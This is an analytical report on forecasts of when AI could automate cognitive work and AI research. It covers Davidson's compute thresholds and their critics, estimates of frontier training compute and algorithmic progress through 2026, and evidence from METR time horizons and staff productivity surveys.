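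Differences between people give a similar answer. From three studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Intuitively, someone at the bottom of that range could do less than 20% of tasks and someone at the top could do all of them. Under the square rule, a tenfold increase in size takes 100 times more training compute. But brain volume in these studies typically varied by only 8–10% around the average, so he was extrapolating a very long way. In one study, the correlation was also weaker between siblings (0.18) than in the full sample (0.33), which suggests that family background explains part of it.

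The brain comparisons also depend on treating intelligence as a single scale. As Davidson points out, someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators have been able to multiply such numbers for decades. He raised his brain-based estimates somewhat to allow for this.

He also looked at progress within single domains. GPT-3 used about 300 times more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guessed that two more increases of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. In Go, about 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo, so four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude, would cover that gap.

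The last argument for a narrow gap is that it is hard to automate part of a job. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, each job requires 90 of them, and companies can use AI in a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then be useless in almost every job until it was close to taking over nearly all of them. Companies can usually reorganise work to get around such problems, but under the definition of "readily" they have only a year to do it.

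Davidson set upper limits on the gap too. The largest training run as of mid-2022, for Google's PaLM, used about 3e24 FLOP, so with full automation at 1e36 FLOP, the gap could be at most about 12 orders of magnitude. He also judged that a model trained with 1e27 FLOP would automate less than 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests (orders of magnitude) | Davidson's weight (1–5) |
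| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute needed for full automation | at most 12 | 5 |
| Differences between domains | about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |
| Limits of 2022 models | at most 9 | 3 |
| Progress within one domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2–3 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | about 3 | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 |

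Davidson settled on four partly by taking a weighted average based on an adjusted version of this table. The training runs, benchmark scores, Elo ratings and brain measurements are data, but none of them measures how much compute it takes to automate paid work. Davidson used his own judgment to estimate that from each kind of evidence, for instance when he added two orders of magnitude for the variety of economic tasks, and he also chose the weights. He called his conclusions from each kind of evidence "very tentative".

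The gap also depends on the requirement. Davidson's best guess for the gap would be two to three orders of magnitude if full automation took only 1e30 FLOP, and five or six if it took 1e38 or more. In the simulations, he redrew any combination of parameters that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He did not redraw the requirement itself because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that existing models had not transformed the economy.

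### A threshold for every level

The model needs a threshold for every percentage of tasks, and it derives them all from just two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the gap. The code fixes several points on a curve and interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. In the central case they are:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Distance below the full requirement | Threshold (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
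| 100% | none | 1e36 |
| 50% | 0.57 × gap | 5e33 |
| 20% | 1 × gap | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.21 × gap | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 1.36 × gap | 4e30 |
| 0% (where automation begins) | 1.5 × gap | 1e30 |

If AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, automation begins at 1e30 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below 1e36. The 1% threshold is a fifth of the way from the 0% point to the 5% point on a logarithmic scale, at 10^(30 + 0.57/5), or about 1.3e30 FLOP. Going from 1% of tasks to 20% therefore takes roughly 100 times more effective compute. Each order of magnitude automates more tasks than the one before. Davidson thought this pattern very likely because recent increases in compute had apparently automated very little.

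The factor of 100 is the least well-supported number in the framework, because Davidson chose it for convenience. His actual best guess was that the gap from 1% to 20% is about as large as the one from 20% to 100%, or larger. But that would have ruled out too many scenarios. With full automation at 1e30 and a gap of four, for example, it would put 1% at about 1e22 FLOP, far below what developers had already spent. (Even the narrower gap puts 1% at about 1e24 in this example, slightly less than PaLM's training run.)

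The choice matters a lot to anyone who uses the curve to infer the threshold for full automation from what models can do with less compute, as a later update did when it lowered the threshold to about 1e32. If models trained with 1e28 effective FLOP can readily perform 1% of tasks, the curve implies full automation at about 1e34, while Davidson's own guess about the lower gap implies 1e36 or more.

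The fixed shape also has the odd effect of lowering the compute estimate for the easiest tasks when the estimate for the hardest ones rises. Suppose evidence showed that the hardest tasks need 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36, while the threshold for 20% stayed at 1e32. The gap would grow from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the model would move the start of automation down from 1e30 to about 3e28. This may be partly right, because if tasks are widely spread above 20%, they may well be widely spread below it too. But with this curve, a forecaster can't assume a wide spread above 20% without also assuming one below it.

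### Criticism of the estimates

The most detailed criticism of the gap is in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments by a reviewer who follows machine-learning research closely. The reviewer argued that Davidson had averaged numbers that were lower bounds. If brain comparisons show that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude, and benchmarks show that it is at least four, then the estimate should be at least four, not their average of three. The reviewer also thought that progress within a single domain was the wrong kind of evidence, since AI has passed the best humans in some fields while barely starting in others. If tasks that need reinforcement learning add another four orders of magnitude, the full gap could exceed eight.

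This seems right about the logic. Davidson concedes in several places that his numbers from brains and single domains are underestimates, and his full report includes the picture of Moravec's landscape that the reviewer asked for. It also gives differences between domains more weight than the other direct estimates of the gap. But it still averages. His best defence is probably the difficulty of automating part of a job, which really does make the gap smaller and which the reviewer's lower bounds leave out. (The reviewer wanted the model to represent such delays directly.)

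A wider gap would also make the 1e36 figure harder to defend. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the curve puts 20% of tasks at 1e28 FLOP and 1% at about 1e24, less than PaLM had already used. Davidson believed that the models of 2022 could not readily perform 1% of tasks, so he would have had to change the shape of the curve or raise the requirement for full automation. His strongest case for slow progress includes a version of this argument, in which the gap sets a minimum for the requirement.

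The same reviewer also thought the requirement might be far too high. Artificial networks might do what the brain does with 1% as many connections, because they have less noise and run faster. If training compute grows as the square of model size, a network 100 times smaller would need 10,000 times less compute, lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 1e32 FLOP. The reviewer also wouldn't have been shocked if a new technique, similar to step-by-step prompting, had led to full automation within a few years. The framework treats every such advance as an increase in efficiency, and the reviewer doubted that this captures a change in the kind of thinking a model does.

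Another objection is that Davidson multiplies algorithmic progress by hardware progress, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer cited measurements in which the advantage of Transformers over the older LSTMs grew with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues also found in 2025. If that trend held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, one such change would be worth about 150 times more than at today's scale, and three would be worth several million times more. The requirement in 2020-FLOP would stay the same, but developers would reach it with much less physical compute than the model predicts.

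Davidson's 1e36 also leaves out the possibility that longer thinking could make up for a smaller training run. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He calculated that by the time anyone could afford a training run of 1e36 FLOP, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. Using some of that power for longer thinking might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, to between 1e33 and 1e35. The reviewer found this option switched off in Davidson's model and urged him to turn it on. Davidson reports that turning it on brings his best-guess date forward by about five years, and he lists the size of the trade-off among the parameters that most affect the speed of the final stage.

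A more basic objection is that the percentage of tasks AI can do may be a poor measure of it, because the economy keeps creating new tasks. AI that can do everything people did in 2020 might not be able to do everything they do later. Davidson replied that his model partly allows for this, because the tasks AI can't yet do become more valuable as it takes over the others. He added that anyone who expects many new tasks should include them in the requirement. But he granted that the objection made the percentages less meaningful to him.

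He also agreed that automating one task often makes related tasks easier to automate, for example by standardising the work. If AI spreads slowly, the thresholds for the remaining tasks should therefore fall over time, but his model keeps them fixed. He left this effect out to keep the model simpler and because his estimates were already very uncertain.

Davidson expected the percentage to be very hard to measure in practice. Someone would have to go through the tasks people do, look up what they earn for each one, and judge whether AI could take it over within a year. He thought this would still allow rough conclusions, and suggested that sceptics could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale of AI ability. An arbitrary scale is good enough for simulating how progress might speed up, but it can't show how far the models of a given year are from 1e36 FLOP.

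## How much training compute have models used since 2023?

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so any estimate of how far today's models are from 1e36 FLOP has to start with outside estimates. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 25 times as much as GPT-4 used in 2023. Most of the best models since GPT-4 probably used much less than Grok 4.

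### How Epoch AI estimates unpublished figures

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for estimating training compute. One counts operations, using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and applies when a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data. Another applies when Epoch knows more about the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice. For example, ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which can perform 1.25e14 FLOP per second. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 × 0.3, or about 8.1e21 FLOP.

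The estimate for GPT-4 uses the same formula with less reliable inputs. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform about 3.1e14 FLOP per second, and Epoch considers 30–50% utilisation typical of large runs. At that utilisation, 95 days of training gives 1.9e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP. Epoch's figure of about 2e25 is at the low end of this range.

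When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the undisclosed model would have needed to get its score. This overestimates the compute of any developer with unusually efficient methods. Using these estimates as evidence of how much compute an ability requires would also be circular, and Epoch advises leaving them out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute.

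Epoch gives each record one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label implies a range of about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP, which seems far too wide if the leak is genuine, because utilisation would then be the main unknown.

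Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours of H100 chip time, costing about $490 million. It based this on details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. An H100 can perform 9.9e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching 5e26 FLOP in 246 million hours requires 57% utilisation. That is above the typical 30–50%, which would give 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Use of 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run may explain this, since it roughly doubles a chip's peak speed.

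Reinforcement learning makes such estimates harder because it uses less of the chips' capacity. In a separate analysis of development costs, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Many people had expected the models of 2026 to need around 1e27 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

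Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI companies' compute, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that used more. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3e26 FLOP, but now thinks it could be about a quarter of that. He halved his guess for the number of chips, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also now guesses that the training used 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, which gets half as many operations out of each chip, so this change lowers the FLOP estimate but not the chip time. Epoch doesn't adjust its figures for precision either, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ by a factor of two in chip time.

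Nesov now uses 3e26 FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5.0. That is about a quarter of an earlier outside guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. He guesses 1.5e27 FLOP, down from 6e27, for the bigger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027.

| Model | Released | Physical training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2e25 | Estimated by Epoch AI from leaked details |
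| Most leading models from GPT-4 to September 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2023–2025 | under about 6e25 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 1e26 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 1e26 | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 2026 | perhaps 3e26 | Guessed by a commentator (Nesov) |
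| Anthropic's next large model | training due to start in January 2027 | perhaps 1.5e27 | Guessed by a commentator (Nesov) |

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment was lower than expected. Anthropic's disclosure makes the lower number look more likely.

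According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in total. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would have produced a run of nearly 5e27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but there is no good public evidence of one even a fifth that size. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer in late 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Such a run would need at least 200,000 chips for months, and he estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and serving users.

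### The largest run is often not the best model

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at coding and many other useful tasks, but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. The new methods improved the later stages so much that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance, though Epoch calls this a rough figure that depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but that would have taken more time and experiments than it could manage with Anthropic ahead on coding.

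Larger training runs haven't always produced clearly better models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals, and Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. So a year's largest run isn't a reliable measure of how much compute that year's best abilities needed. For 2025, they may have needed several times less compute than the largest run used.

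However, these totals cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 did. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and nobody has settled whether the smaller model's total should include the larger one's. If it should, some of the low totals for recent models are underestimates. Davidson accounts for experiments separately in his requirement, but doesn't specify how to count the larger model's compute.

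### How fast do algorithms improve?

The physical totals leave out better algorithms, which account for much of the difference between a model from 2022 and one from 2026. The first well-known measurement came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the amount had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI uses a faster rate of 3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2x to 6x. More recent studies mostly fall near the lower part of that interval once their totals are expressed as yearly rates:

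| What was measured | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching AlexNet at classifying images (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Matching GPT-2 at predicting text (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | 2.5x |
| MMLU-Pro, techniques shared across the field (Mertens and colleagues) | 2022–2025 | 2.3x |
| Hard mathematics, same method (Mertens and colleagues) | 2022–2025 | 2.7x |

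Davidson's assumption works out at only 1.3x a year, while the fastest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected is 10x.

The choice of task explains part of the disagreement. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model start-up Magic, compares the company's training method with those behind leading open-weight models by measuring how well the resulting models predict text they haven't seen. To match DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic needed 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, its advantage was 47-fold on code but only 15-fold on mathematics. Mathematics was thus Magic's strongest subject in one comparison and its weakest in the other, probably because the developers chose different mixes of training data. These gaps between developers at one moment don't directly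 measure yearly progress, but a 47-fold gap equals more than three years of progress at 3x a year. An estimate of the rate can therefore change a lot depending on whose models it follows.

The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the scale of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, the design saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 1e20 FLOP but makes a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real techniques behave like this, researchers who measure how little compute it now takes to match GPT-2 will miss most of the gain, because GPT-2 was a small model. Today's frontier models are far larger, so applying a rate measured on small models could make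 their totals in 2022-FLOP much too low. Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare algorithms every few months at close to their current scale, which would avoid most of this problem, and he urges them to publish the data.

The rate may also have risen recently. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports how well 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and lower values mean better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

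This curve can't give us a rate of algorithmic progress, because larger training runs also lower perplexity. Nesov guesses that the new pretraining techniques of 2026 are worth about 3x in effective compute, or one year of progress at Epoch's central rate, though this would come on top of that year's other improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

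### Recent models in 2022-FLOP

The table below converts the physical totals into 2022-FLOP at three rates of algorithmic progress, applied from 2022 to each model's release year. The slow rate is the bottom of Epoch's interval, the middle rate is Epoch's central estimate, and the fast rate is the highest that Cunningham and colleagues found.

| Model | Physical FLOP | 2022-FLOP at 2x a year | At 3x a year | At 10x a year |
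| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 4e25 | 6e25 | 2e26 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | above 1e26 | above 8e26 | above 2.7e27 | above 1e29 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 4e27 | 1.4e28 | 5e29 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 1e26 | under 1.6e27 | under 8e27 | under 1e30 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (2026) | 3e26 | 5e27 | 2.4e28 | 3e30 |

For Fable 5.0, the slow and fast rates give estimates that differ by a factor of about 600, so the choice of rate matters more than even a tenfold error in the physical compute estimate. It also affects which of Davidson's thresholds the model has passed. At 10x a year, Fable 5.0 has passed the start of automation (1e30) and the 1% threshold (1.3e30), but is five and a half orders of magnitude short of 1e36. At 3x a year, it is still a factor of 40 below the start of automation.

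The slower columns place most of the 2026 Claude models below Grok 4, which looks wrong because some of them advanced the frontier a year later. If a model that took at most 1e26 FLOP in 2026 has more effective compute than one that took 5e26 in 2025, efficiency must have grown more than fivefold. Either algorithms improved faster than 3x that year, or Anthropic was already well ahead of xAI in efficiency. The second is probably at least part of the explanation. Some observers suspected at the time that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' better algorithms, and one of them told Transformer that xAI had tried to brute-force its way to a result. Using a single rate for the whole field treats every developer as equally efficient, so the table is more useful for estimating roughly where the frontier is than for ranking models.

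### Was GPT-5 a 10,000-fold advance on GPT-4?

In the AI Futures Project's model, effective compute rose 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out less than two and a half years apart. The increase in physical compute can explain only a small part of this. If GPT-5 took three times as much compute as GPT-4, algorithms would have to account for the remaining factor of 3,300 by improving about 29x a year. Even if GPT-5 had used as much compute as Grok 4, algorithms would have had to improve 12x a year, faster than any rate in the table.

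The project's argument for such a large number is reasonable. It measures effective compute by what models can do, especially on long programming tasks, where older models do not catch up however much compute they use on each answer. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, while GPT-5 can often manage tasks of more than two hours. The usual measurements of algorithmic progress mostly track text prediction or exam scores, so they may capture little of this improvement. The tenfold reduction in pretraining compute that Epoch attributes to reasoning methods would close some of the gap, but not most of it.

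OpenAI's own data suggest the opposite if only pretraining counts. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in the meantime, which may distort the comparison. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A 10,000-fold gain would then have to come almost entirely from those later stages.

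GPT-5's position in 2022-FLOP therefore depends heavily on what one measures. The estimates here use the middle column's value of 6e25 2022-FLOP for GPT-4 and again assume that GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's physical compute. If only text prediction after pretraining counts, GPT-5 is still around 6e25. With three years of progress at 3x, it is at 1.6e27, and an extra factor of ten for reasoning raises that to 1.6e28. Using the AI Futures figure, it is at 6e29.

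These estimates for a single model span four orders of magnitude, as wide as Davidson's whole gap between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them. The highest estimate is probably the most relevant to automating programming, because it is based on programming work. It applies much less clearly to cognitive tasks in general, where reasoning training may have helped less.

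## How much AI research can these models do?

If estimates of one model's effective compute can differ by a factor of 10,000, we can't use compute alone to judge how far that model is from full automation. Forecasters can also use the share of work that models already do. This share is probably the most informative observation available, because several forecasting models convert it into an estimate of how much more effective compute full automation needs. On Davidson's central curve for cognitive tasks, full automation is 5.4 orders of magnitude away when AI can do 5% of tasks, but only 2.3 away at 50%. If AI research tasks follow a similar curve, a forecaster who thinks the share is 5% when it is really 50% will overestimate the threshold by a factor of more than 1,000. The AI Futures Project's model uses related measurements, including how much AI speeds up software engineers, to estimate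 the compute an Automated Coder needs.

AI research is the obvious place to measure what share of tasks AI could readily perform, because AI companies use their own models heavily and have begun to publish figures about it. But the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, as *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned in January 2026. Nobody has directly measured the share for research tasks, so it has to be inferred from other measurements.

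### How long a task can a model finish?

A model's METR time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and has nothing to do with how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If success depends on the logarithm of task length, the curve is:

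P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h if β is 1, and on tasks a tenth as long as h if β is 0.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
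| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
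| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one working week | – |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. These figures predate a March correction that lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that figure from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

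Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but faster towards the end. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days with the enlarged set of tasks and 165 days with the old one. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, so the measured rate depends a good deal on which tasks METR includes.

These measurements are least reliable for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set had been timed with people, and METR's staff estimated the rest or used other records. METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These errors are small compared with the 200-fold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but they matter more when judging whether a particular model has reached a given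 threshold.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 models, finds that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold increase. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the growth since then reflects a larger gain in ability than the same number of doublings did before.

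A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to reliability. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. A company could hand over tasks like those four without much checking.

METR's tasks are also easier for AI than most real work of the same length. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria a computer can check. The people whose times set the task lengths had no prior knowledge of the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

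### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. METR staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll, about ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours.

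By March she considered her forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks ten months later. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The time horizon of a working week reported in November is close to the top of her January range but well short of her revised guess. However, METR had changed its tasks in between, and companies have stronger unreleased models.

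Cotra also questioned whether the measure still makes sense for very long tasks. People can rarely split an hour of debugging between several workers, but they can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If a year-long project consists of tasks lasting a few weeks each, AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, full automation of AI research might not require a time horizon of years.

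She gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. Some other forecasters thought 10% was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again.

### Research problems and research judgement

METR's RE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering more directly. Its seven open-ended problems each involve improving some starting code, for example by making it run faster or by lowering a model's loss. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. According to Cotra, the best models were already scoring above 1 by January 2026.

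The RE-Bench results are evidence that models can do a difficult part of AI research, but the benchmark has only seven problems, and people had already chosen each problem and the score to optimise. Some of the tasks behind METR's time horizons also come from RE-Bench, so the two sets of results are not independent.

METR's November update included tasks without such a number. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

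Anthropic found better results on smaller decisions when its researchers took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked Claude to choose the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The results are compatible, because choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing a useful project. Researchers spend far more of their day choosing next steps, but a mistake in choosing the project can waste months.

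### Do researchers work faster?

METR has also measured how AI affects people's work. Its first study found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* recounts. A later study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was an underestimate because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. The studies are a useful check on people's impressions, but AI companies' staff use newer models and may have learned to use them better.

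Anthropic surveyed its staff in spring 2026, and the geometric mean of their estimates was a 4x increase in productivity. (VibeCodeHQ, a news site, describes the survey as a poll of 130 people and gives 4x as the median.) A survey seven months earlier gave 1.25x. Staff may well exaggerate, but they would have to exaggerate much more than before for that to explain the whole rise from 1.25x to 4x.

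"4x" could mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4x "serial labour acceleration" as one where the company would be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but employees who all work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. This is worth much more than having four times as many employees. It is also different from saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, because people use AI for many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

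Redwood's guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x for all of Anthropic's work and 1.75x for research engineering. Its author thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the number closer to 1.5x than 4x. If 4x were right, the author would expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

Redwood estimates the effect on research with a simple formula:

Speed of AI research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

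L is serial labour acceleration and C is the increase in compute for experiments. With no extra compute, 4x faster staff would make research about 2.15x faster. If research produces two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest, overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x faster. If staff were 1.55x faster, the same calculation gives 1.2x. The exponent on labour is uncertain, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, 4x faster staff would make overall progress 1.3x to 2.1x faster.

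OpenAI asked its researchers more precisely what they would give up to keep coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a team with agents does as well on 70% of its compute as it would on all of it without them, Redwood's formula implies a serial labour acceleration of about 1.3x. The headcount answer implies that having agents is as good as having 1.67 times as many people. Both figures come from hypothetical choices, but they are much closer to Redwood's guess than to 4x.

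Estimates of the overall effect rose during 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, a heavily redacted METR study concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. By Redwood's formula, that would require a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3x, more than even the staff survey had suggested in spring. Newer models may have provided the extra acceleration, or the formula may overstate how much is needed, but the redactions make the doubling hard to assess.

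### What happens to the tasks researchers hand over?

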